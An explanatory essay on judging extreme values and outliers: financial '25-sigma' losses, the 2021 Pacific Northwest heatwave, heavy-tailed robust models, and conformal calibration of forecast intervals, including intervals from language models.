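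The second reading is strong evidence only if its errors are independent of the first's. If there is even a 10 percent chance that whatever made the first thermometer wrong also affected the second, such as a faulty shared power supply, the odds still favour an error by about 160 to 1. Two readings from one device, or two newspaper stories based on one press release, provide little more evidence than one.

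A confirmed reading is also evidence against the normal curve. If the forecaster gave the Student-t a 1 percent chance beforehand, then once we rule out a data error, the odds are about 770 to 1 that the Student-t is the better description.

### Ten standard deviations at a hedge fund

Taleb applies this reasoning to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, a move of 10 standard deviations, and offered its rarity as an excuse. Nobody doubted the loss, so it could not be dismissed as a data error. Taleb compares the partners to someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler and so learns more about the ruler than about the table.

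Under a normal distribution, a loss of at least 10 standard deviations has a probability of 1 in 1.3 × 10^23. (The book has a minus sign in the exponent by mistake.) Under a Student-t distribution with a tail exponent of 2, the probability is 1 in 203. After such a loss, someone who had thought the two distributions equally likely should give the normal a probability of about 2 × 10^−21, or about 2 × 10^−15 if they had been 99.9999 percent sure of it.

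The comparison is slightly unfair because a Student-t distribution with exponent 2 has infinite variance, so it has no finite standard deviation to match. With 3 degrees of freedom and equal standard deviations, the probability is about 1 in 4,800, which does little to help the partners.

Rejecting the fund's model is easier than saying what should replace it. If losses were normal but their standard deviation was three times what the fund believed, the loss was 3.3 standard deviations, with a probability of about 1 in 2,300. That explains the loss rather better than the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom does. Taleb recommends rejecting the normal distribution after any event beyond 4 or 5 standard deviations. A limit of 5 is sensible, but a limit of 4 would reject the normal distribution too often in long records. In 10,000 independent normal values, the chance of at least one beyond 4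 standard deviations is 47 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for 5.

### Goldman Sachs's 25-standard-deviation moves

By August 2007, a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27 percent of its value that year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators wrote that such events should happen once in 100,000 years.

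Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out what the normal distribution implies, counting 250 trading days to the year.

| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in every |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 13,900 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years |

A loss of 25 standard deviations on a given day is about as likely as winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. The commentators' figure of once in 100,000 years would be right for a loss of about 5.4 standard deviations.

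In a footnote, Dowd and colleagues respond to the objection that real losses have fat, or heavy, tails. They call it true but irrelevant, because moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave an impossibly small probability, and they invite anyone who disagrees to do the calculation. For a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the probability is about 1 in 74,000, or one such day in roughly 295 years. The footnote is therefore wrong, because the heavier tail moves the decimal point by more than 130 places. With hundreds of large funds in business, one of them could well have such a day in any given year.

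Viniar's "several days in a row" is harder to explain as chance. Under the same Student-t, two consecutive losses of that size would still occur only once in about 22 million years if the days were independent.

There is also a limit for every distribution, used by Klebanov and Volchenkova (2018) in *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails*. At most 1/k² of a distribution can lie k or more standard deviations from its mean. For 25 standard deviations, that is one day in 625. Three such days in one week are as many as the limit allows, on average, in seven and a half years of trading. The most likely explanation is that Goldman's figure for the standard deviation was far too small for the markets that August, a model error that changing the shape of the tails would not have fixed.

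### A heatwave that fitted curves had ruled out

In late June 2021, the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada had its hottest weather on record. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged the daily maximum temperature over the region around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. This average peaked at 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C.

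Measurement error was never a serious possibility, because hundreds of weather stations recorded the heat at once, weather services had forecast it several days ahead, and British Columbia had an estimated 619 excess deaths. Meteorologists also know what caused the heat. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) lists a very strong ridge of high pressure, clear skies near the summer solstice, sinking air that warmed as it was compressed, and winds that kept cool sea air away.

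The statistical fits were another matter. Philip and colleagues used the generalised extreme value distribution, which combines the three families of maxima in one formula, and let it shift with global warming. Its shape parameter decides which family applies. When the parameter is negative, the distribution has an upper limit, which lies above the curve's location, a point near the middle of the yearly maxima, by

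scale / |shape|.

The curve fitted to the years up to 2020 described the data very well and had an upper limit of 35.5 degrees, give or take 1.3, so the observed 39.7 was impossible under this curve. But the limit depends heavily on the shape parameter, which 71 yearly maxima determine poorly. With a scale of 1.7 degrees, a shape of −0.4 puts the limit 4.25 degrees above the location parameter, and −0.2 puts it 8.5 degrees above.

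Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. The first still left out 2021 but allowed only curves that made 39.7 °C possible. The shape parameter rose from about −0.4 to −0.2, the fit to earlier years became noticeably worse, and the heatwave's estimated return period was at least 10,000 years. The second fit included 2021 and gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. They found none of the three fits fully satisfying and used the last, so their estimate of how rare the heatwave was depends partly on the heatwave itself.

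#### Why the fits failed

McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, tested the method on 50 simulations of the years 1850 to 2020 from one climate model. They chose 351 places in the simulations with temperature statistics like the Pacific Northwest's and at least one extreme hot spell. At each place, they fitted the same kind of curve to the 71 years before that spell. In 64 percent of the places, the curve gave the coming heat a probability of zero, although that heat then occurred in the simulation. The curve passed a standard test of fit at 350 of the 351 places.

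This is strong evidence that the 2021 result was an ordinary failure of the method and that no new kind of weather is needed to explain it. The 64 percent failure rate is relevant to someone who uses the method after a disaster, but it is not the method's general failure rate, because the places were chosen for having an extreme. Zeder (2023) reached a compatible result with simulated data in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, finding that short records make rare heatwaves look rarer than they are.

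Other analyses of the same temperature records gave better answers. Clarkson, Eastoe and Leeson (2022), in *The importance of context in extreme value analysis*, fitted yearly maxima at 140 stations and found that 41 percent of the stations had exceeded the highest temperature the fit allowed. They then fitted all the unusually hot days, which gave them at least 419 values per station instead of 71. Under this second fit, every station's temperature was possible, and the longest return period was 559 years. The fit treats hot days as independent, though they come in runs. For Portland alone, *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution and estimates a return period of 300 to 1,000 years.

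Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, pooled information from neighbouring stations. When they fitted each station separately, 38 percent of stations exceeded the estimated limit. Adding drought, ocean conditions and urban growth reduced this to 28 percent, sharing information about local climate reduced it to 10.3 percent, and accounting for one heatwave striking many stations together reduced it to 3.4 percent. Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* concludes that the heatwave did not "break" statistical methods. That is fair, but although Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to data from before 2021, they designed it afterwards, knowing it had to treat this heatwave as possible.

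#### How rare it was

Estimates of how rare the 2021 temperatures were still differ by a factor of 100. In McKinnon and Simpson's climate model, the most extreme of these temperatures occur at a given place about once in 100,000 years, while Philip and colleagues estimated about once in 1,000 years.

Both groups point out that people studied this region because it had the heatwave. Philip and colleagues estimate that the world's land can fit about 60 separate heatwaves of this size, so a 1,000-year event should happen somewhere roughly every 15 years. McKinnon and Simpson count about 156,000 distinct weather events worldwide in a century and call bad luck the most likely explanation. This explanation is somewhat hard to believe given their own figures. With 30 independent regions, a 100,000-year event in early summer should strike one of them about every 3,300 years, though counting other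 seasons would shorten that interval considerably.

So the thermometer readings were right and the fitted limit was wrong, but nobody can yet say whether the weather was very rare or moderately rare. If a curve gives an event zero probability and the event happens, the curve is wrong, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Ruling out that curve doesn't establish which of the remaining curves to use.

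### How heavy-tailed models discount an outlier

Statisticians sometimes have to estimate something from data that include a suspicious value nobody can recheck. Bayesian statisticians study this problem under the name "resolution of conflict". *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) traces this work back to Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. When two sources of information disagree strongly, the estimate stays close to the one with the lighter tail. For the pupil with a score of 8, for example, the best estimate of ability stayed near the score when abilities had the heavy tail, and near the average when the errors did.

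The reason is that the two curves penalize large errors differently, where the penalty is the logarithm of how improbable the error is. For a normal distribution, the penalty is half the squared distance, so shifting an estimate one unit towards a reading 11 units away reduces it by 10.5. For a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, the penalty is 2 ln(1 + distance²/3), and the same shift reduces it by only 0.37, which the ordinary readings near the estimate easily outweigh.

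Suppose nine readings of a length are all 100, a tenth is higher, and the errors have a scale of 1. The table shows how far the tenth reading moves the best estimate.

| Tenth reading | Shift with normal errors | Shift with Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 103 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 110 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.003 |

With normal errors, an outlier can pull the estimate any distance, but with Student-t errors the pull peaks at about 0.1, for a reading a little under 2 units away, and then fades as the reading moves farther away. Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, think this gradual fading is right because a moderately distant reading might not be an outlier and should keep some influence.

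Gagnon shows the same thing for a line fitted to 20 points. As the last point moves upward, the normal model's slope follows it, but the Student-t model's slope does not.

If the errors really are normal, a Student-t model with 4 degrees of freedom needs about 11 percent more data than a normal model for the same precision. Heavy-tailed models can also fail to limit the influence of outliers enough when the outliers are numerous and close to the rest of the data. In an experiment described by Gagnon and Desgagné, researchers timed rats crossing a box after different numbers of electric shocks. A normal model fitted to all the data gave a slope of −0.61, while a method that limits the influence of very distant points gave −0.41. Outliers still noticeably affected a Bayesian model with even heavier tails than the Student-t's, pulling its fit towards them.

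A low weight also doesn't show whether a value is wrong. The calculation is the same for a misprint and a true extreme, because it finds only that the value is little help in estimating the typical case. That suits measuring the length of a table, but not estimating the risk of a deadly heatwave, where the discounted value may be the most important one in the record.

### Why a wider search collects errors

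Adding more records doesn't change the odds that a reading at a fixed distance is an error. Ten times as many readings from the buoy will contain ten times as many genuine values near 6 degrees and ten times as many errors there. But adding records can change which reading is the most extreme. Genuine extremes move outward slowly as the number of records grows, while errors are scattered across the whole range from the start.

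The next table returns to the buoy, with 1 error in 1,000 records and independent readings.

| Records searched | Errors expected | Chance that the most extreme record is an error, normal population | The same, Student-t population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 61% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If 1 in 1,000 records is wrong, the most extreme of 100 records will usually be a true value, but the most extreme of 10,000 will nearly always be a mistake, even if the tail is heavy.

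*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* applies much the same reasoning to news. It points out that if something happens to one person in a billion each month, it will happen eight times a month among 8 billion people, and that the same arithmetic applies to hoaxes, misunderstandings and bizarre motives. After the 2016 American election, many people took a series of bomb threats against Jewish institutions as a sign of a wave of antisemitism. It turned out that one man in Israel had made many of the threats, and an American journalist had made some of the others. Anyone who had suggested this before it was known would have seemed to be making excuses.

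The sensible response to a wide search is to demand more checking as the search grows. The essay goes too far when it concludes that we may eventually have to ignore all anecdotes, because its table only describes unchecked reports. If a check catches 99 percent of errors and passes every true value, the 10,000 records are left with 0.1 errors on average instead of 10, and the most extreme one is again usually genuine. Checks that share a flaw aren't enough, because they can miss the same errors. Bailey gave the same explanation for why uncaught mistakes give scientific measurements their heavy tails.

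### Whether a heavy tail can excuse anything

Many people distrust this approach because it seems to let forecasters excuse any bad miss by saying that the tail was heavier than expected. Taleb recalls that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot made this complaint about people who keep the normal distribution and add sudden jumps to it after a crash, since one can always fit jumps afterwards. The complaint applies equally to anyone who adds a heavy tail after a miss.

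A forecaster who explains a miss by a heavy tail must also use that tail in later forecasts. If they go back to their old intervals, the explanation was only an excuse. Someone who adopts the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom must widen future 99.9 percent intervals from 3.29 to 7.46 standard deviations on either side. They must also expect about 62 values in every 10,000 to fall beyond 4 standard deviations, where the normal distribution predicts 0.6. If only five of the next 10,000 independent values fall that far out, the Student-t tail is wrong too.

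Klebanov and Volchenkova raise a different objection, that distant outliers don't prove a heavy tail, as changing variability has already illustrated. They define an outlier as a value that is impossible or extremely improbable under a particular model, so the same value can be an outlier for one model and ordinary for another. In one of their simulations, 71 values in 75 fall evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the rest fall evenly between −1 and 1. No value can lie outside that wider range, so the distribution has no tail. Yet about 1.5 percent of its values are more than 5 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.00006 percent for a normal distribution.

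A sharp central peak with a wide, thin base can look like a heavy tail. The suggestion that heavier tails may mean fewer outliers is true only in a special sense. When the variance is infinite, the standard deviation of a sample keeps growing as data arrive, so the share of values beyond any fixed number of standard deviations shrinks to zero. This doesn't help someone planning for the largest losses, which are measured in money rather than standard deviations.

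The two descriptions make different predictions about future values. In the simulation, no value can exceed 6.9 standard deviations, so one confirmed value at 10 would rule it out as an explanation. Until such a value appears, several explanations may fit equally well.

### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, because finding a mistake early saves the rest of the work.

1. Go back to the original record. Look for a wrong unit, a misplaced decimal point, swapped digits or a value that belongs to another case. Examine some ordinary records in the same way, or the errors that happen to look normal will stay in.
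2. Ask how the case came to your attention, and count the members and metrics that someone searched to find it. If nobody knows, work out how large a search would make it unremarkable.
3. Get a second measurement from a different instrument or person, and ask what the two could have in common. For an event that is over, such as a heatwave, look for its other effects.
4. Calculate the chance of the case under at least two tails, one thin and one heavy, fitted without it. If it is improbable under both, suspect the data again before inventing a third.
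5. Check the scale as well as the shape. A standard deviation from a calm period can make an ordinary bad day look like a miracle.
6. Find out whether the case belongs to a different population, as Robert Wadlow did because of his growth disorder.
7. If the question is still open, keep the value, mark it as doubtful, and give the results both with and without it.

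## Correcting intervals that miss too often

The right correction depends on why the intervals miss. A forecaster whose intervals are all too narrow should widen them, but if most of the misses fall on one side, moving the intervals reduces the misses without adding width. Suppose intervals for men's heights have the right width, but their centre is one standard deviation, or 7 centimetres, too low. They will miss 9.3 percent of the time, nearly always because the man is taller than the upper limit. Widening them by 31 percent would bring the misses down to 2 percent, but so would moving them up by 7 centimetres. For members of a population picked out by their extreme measurements, it is better to shrink the estimates towards the mean.

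### Widening from a forecaster's own record

The simplest correction is to multiply the width of future intervals by the factor used earlier to compare the students, executives and language models. If a forecaster's 98 percent intervals have contained 90 percent of outcomes, and the errors are normal, they should be 1.41 times as wide in future. That factor is the normal multiplier for 98 percent (2.326) divided by the one for 90 percent (1.645).

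A short record gives only a rough estimate of the factor by which to widen the intervals. Five misses in 50 forecasts is 90 percent coverage, and raising that to 98 percent takes a factor of 1.41 if the errors are normal. But the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 3.3 to 21.8 percent, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.09 to 1.89. The pulls, which are the errors divided by the stated standard deviations, narrow this range somewhat because they use all 50 forecasts. If they also give a factor of 1.41, its range is 1.18 to 1.76. Both ranges assume normal errors. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, going from 90 to 98 percent coverage takes a factor of 1.93.

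People with no record of how their own ranges have performed can use someone else's. In December 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a way to do this for ranges based on judgement. He saw that people who know their ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened them and can't tell how much further to go, so he starts from an uncorrected range. You write down a guess and some reasonable bounds, without thinking hard about percentages, and assume that the bounds would contain the truth about a third of the time, as the middle ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's students did. The students' ranges needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, so Gelman multiplies the width by 1.5 to get a 50 percent range, and by another 3 to get a 95 percent range. For positive quantities he does this on a logarithmic scale.

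He tried it on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. His first range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, which he widened to a 50 percent range of 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range. One success is little evidence of calibration, and the method can produce implausible limits. Its 95 percent range would be 1,200 to 1.7 million yards, and a player gaining 300 yards a game would need about 350 seasons to reach the upper end.

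But Alpert and Raiffa's students were trying to give 50 percent ranges, while Gelman found it hard to imagine a figure below his lower bound. Bounds as loose as his probably contain the truth much more than a third of the time. Anyone who adopts the method should calculate the factor from how often their own loose bounds contain the truth. Gelman sent the idea to Jon Baron, a psychologist, who doubted that any mathematical fix would work consistently and had more hope for psychological methods.

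### Split conformal calibration

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, uses the past errors themselves, so it doesn't assume that they are normally distributed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction, which needs past cases that the forecaster didn't use to build the forecasting method.

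1. Score each past case by how far the outcome was beyond the nearer end of its interval. If the outcome was inside, the score is minus its distance from the nearer end.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the required level, round up to a whole number k, and find the k-th score.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that score, or inwards if it is negative.

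Suppose a forecaster wants 80 percent intervals for temperature and has nine past cases, with scores of −3, −2.4, −1.9, −1.1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 degrees. Three of the nine intervals missed. k is 0.8 × 10, or 8, and the eighth score is 1.5. A new interval of 15 to 20 degrees therefore becomes 13.5 to 21.5, which is 3 degrees wider. The correction works because the next case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It has an 80 percent chance of being one of the lowest eight, in which case the widened interval contains the outcome.

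A 98 percent interval needs at least 49 past cases. The same minimum applied to each bin in the forecasts of war deaths. With 49 cases, k is 49, so the worst past miss sets the width. With 48 cases, k is 0.98 × 49 = 48.02, rounded up to 49, but there is no 49th score, so only an infinitely wide interval would keep the guarantee. Correcting the two ends separately, with a 1 percent miss rate at each, requires at least 99 cases.

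Corrected intervals can still miss too often when the forecaster has only the minimum number of past cases. The 98 percent is an average over all the sets of past cases the forecaster might have had, and coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the variance of that coverage as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the permitted miss rate and n is the number of past cases. With 49 cases, the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, and the corrected intervals have a 14 percent chance of missing more than 4 percent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which at a level of 98 percent would usually give coverage between 97 and 98.8 percent.

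The method also assumes exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from one unchanging distribution meet this assumption. It fails when summer forecasts are used to correct winter ones, or when someone picks out a case because it was startling. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across cases, not to each group.

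Adding the same distance to every interval makes little sense if some forecasts are much less certain than others. The forecaster can instead divide each past error by the uncertainty stated for that case, find the required quantile of these ratios, and multiply each new stated uncertainty by that quantile. This adds more width to intervals that were already wider.

### Conformal corrections for language models

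In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested the method on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10^13 for the pennies). The study used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. Nominal 99 percent intervals contained the answer about 65 percent of the time, averaged over three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

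Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63 percent at a nominal 90 percent, 59 percent at 95 and 64 percent at 99. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its own distribution, so when asked for a 99 percent interval, it covers 99 percent of that part. If that part holds 65 percent of the probability, coverage at the three levels should be 58, 62 and 64 percent, roughly matching the results. The newer models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested did widen their intervals when asked for a higher level, though not enough.

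The conformal correction brought coverage at the 99 percent level close to 99 percent. It also improved the Winkler score. The 54 percent improvement given in the paper's abstract is for GPT-4o-mini alone, whose score fell from 237.57 to 108.98, while the 59.4 percent given in the text is for the average of the three models.

The corrected intervals may still be too wide to be useful. The score for a 99 percent interval is its width plus 200 times the distance of any miss. If the score is measured in powers of ten, as the answers are, and 1 percent of intervals miss, an average score of 109 means either the intervals are at least 50 powers of ten wide on average or the misses are about 30 powers of ten outside the interval. The correction adds the same number of powers to every interval, so a few very hard questions widen the intervals for all the easy ones.

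Epstein and colleagues also tried a method that needs no past cases, building intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to the possible answers. Coverage at the 99 percent level rose to 90 percent. The score improved at the 95 and 99 percent levels but got worse at the 90 percent level.

Intervals from larger and more recent models also needed a big correction. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95 percent intervals for figures such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The intervals contained the true figure 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Conformal calibration brought most of these rates close to 95 percent.

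Hobor and colleagues report that the correction makes intervals 2 to 5 times as wide, but their formula implies 4 to 10 times. It divides each error by the full width of the original interval, then extends the new interval by 2 to 5 of those widths on each side of the estimate. They also advise collecting at least 15 calibration cases for each model and subject, although a 95 percent level requires at least 19. They had at most 30 cases per group, so the largest error in each group set the width.

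For some of the health questions, widening the intervals added more width than necessary. The models' median estimate was 18 percent when the true median was 40.3 percent, so moving the estimates upwards would have removed part of the error without adding any width.

### Misses concentrated in some conditions

Intervals can have the right coverage overall and still miss too often when the forecaster most needs them. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) compared two remedies using hourly British electricity prices for 2025. A neural network's 90 percent intervals contained 89.5 percent of all prices but only 12 percent of those above £200 per megawatt-hour.

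Conformal calibration, updated daily from the previous 60 days, raised overall coverage at the 80 percent level from 77.8 to 80.1 percent and increased the average interval width from £23.0 to £24.6. At the 90 percent level, however, coverage of prices above £200 rose only to 19 percent. The correction widened the intervals in calm and risky hours alike, because it used no information about when a spike was coming.

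The other remedy was to combine the network with two other models. One of them, a quantile regression forest, bases its forecasts on prices from similar past conditions, so it can predict a repeat of a past spike but never a price above the highest on record. The combination learned to rely more on the forest in the tails and more on the network in the middle. Coverage above £200 rose to 65 percent, overall coverage was 90.0 percent, and the average interval width was £32.8, compared with £32.5 for the network alone.

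The results for spikes are tentative because only 52 hours had prices above £200, many of them in January. Grouping hours by their actual price also creates the forecaster's dilemma, so even ideal intervals would probably contain fewer than 90 percent of the spikes. The Winkler score is better evidence because it counts every hour. The combination improved it from 51.2 to 44.1, while conformal calibration worsened it slightly, to 51.7.

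### Levels too high for the data

Ordinary conformal calibration needs 999 past cases for a 99.9 percent interval and 9,999 for a 99.99 percent one. Planning flood defences or bank reserves may require such levels even when far fewer cases are available. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) avoid this limit by fitting a curve to the largest past scores and using it to estimate the required score.

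The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory recommends for values above a high threshold u. If a share p of past scores exceeds u, the score needed for a permitted miss rate α is

u + (s/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1],

where s is the scale and ξ is the shape. A positive shape gives a heavy tail, zero gives an exponential one, and a negative shape gives a tail with an upper limit.

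Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 past scores, 50 of which exceed 2 degrees, and the scale is 1 degree. For a 99.99 percent interval, p/α is 0.05/0.0001, or 500. The forecaster would have to add 5.6 degrees if the shape is −0.2, 8.2 degrees if it is 0, and 16.9 degrees if it is 0.25. Fifty scores are too few to tell which shape is right, because the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.14.

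Pasche and colleagues therefore split the permitted miss rate between the risk that the next score exceeds the true quantile and the risk that they have underestimated the quantile. For a 99.99 percent interval, they can estimate the 99.995 percent quantile and use the upper end of its 99.995 percent confidence interval instead of the best estimate. This widens the intervals, which in their simulations were often wider than necessary, especially when the tail was thin. Using the best estimate alone gave too many misses with small samples.

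They also tested the method on daily flows of the river Aare in Bern, using 10 years for calibration and the next 38 for testing. At the 99.99 percent level, the ordinary method gave infinite intervals, while the new one gave finite intervals that met the target with each forecasting model they applied it to. This is a weak test, because a correct method would miss only 1.4 times on average in those 38 years. If days were independent, a method with twice the permitted miss rate would still have a 23 percent chance of missing no more than once.

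The method must assume that the tail beyond the data continues the curve fitted to the largest scores, and that future cases resemble past ones. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and Pasche and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a quantile beyond the data without further assumptions. They left out the river's flows after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution of flows. The method can weight past cases differently, which the study did to account for the seasons, but weighting can't account for a change that hasn't happened yet.

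### Replacing a thin tail

If the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the forecaster can calculate the interval from a Student-t distribution instead. The table shows the effect for 3 degrees of freedom and an unchanged standard deviation.

| Level | Normal, in standard deviations | Student-t, in standard deviations | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.36 | 0.83 |
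| 98% | 2.33 | 2.62 | 1.13 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 7.46 | 2.3 |
| 99.99% | 3.89 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| 99.9999% | 4.89 | 75 | 15 |

At 98 percent, the correction makes the interval 13 percent wider, which most users could accept. At 99.9999 percent, the interval becomes 15 times as wide, and a small change in the degrees of freedom would greatly alter its width.

The correction is smaller for the most consistent measurements Bailey studied, whose errors had about 10 degrees of freedom. If the reported uncertainty is used as the scale of the distribution, a 98 percent interval extends 2.76 uncertainties on either side of the measured value instead of 2.33, and a 99.9 percent interval extends 4.59 instead of 3.29.

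### Allowing for a wrong model

A heavier tail is still a model, and it may be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possible flaw.

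A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They also calculate from studies of hospital drug charts that about 1 to 2 percent of doses are wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

An interval can include the same allowance. Suppose a forecaster gives a normal model a 99 percent chance of being right and thinks that, if it is wrong, the true standard deviation is three times as large. To contain 98 percent of outcomes across both cases, the interval has to be only 4 percent wider than the normal model implies. A 99.9 percent interval has to be 50 percent wider, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the case where the model is wrong.

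When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but only for ordinary probabilities.

### Why no record can verify one in a million

When a record contains no misses, the rule of three gives a simple estimate of how high the miss rate could still be. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this rule, which drug regulators use for side effects that nobody has seen in a trial. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. With 3,000 patients, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

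To lower the limit to one in a million, a forecaster would need 3 million independent cases without a miss, or about 8,200 years of daily forecasts. Even that wouldn't prove the claim, since a higher miss rate could also produce that record by luck. A million cases without a miss would be weaker evidence, because even at twice the claimed rate, or two misses in a million, a forecaster would have such a record 14 percent of the time.

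Conditions would also have to stay the same for all those years, and nobody could tell from the record, to within one chance in a million, that the next case will be like the earlier ones. At the buoy's rate of 1 data error in 1,000 readings, a million readings would also contain about 1,000 wrong ones, any of which could create a false miss or hide a real one.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Some aircraft systems must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

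Claims this strong must therefore rest partly on an argument about how the system works. A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, like the buoy's second thermometer. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is then 1 in a million. But if a flaw in one has even a 1 percent chance of also affecting the other, that chance rises to at least 1 in 100,000.
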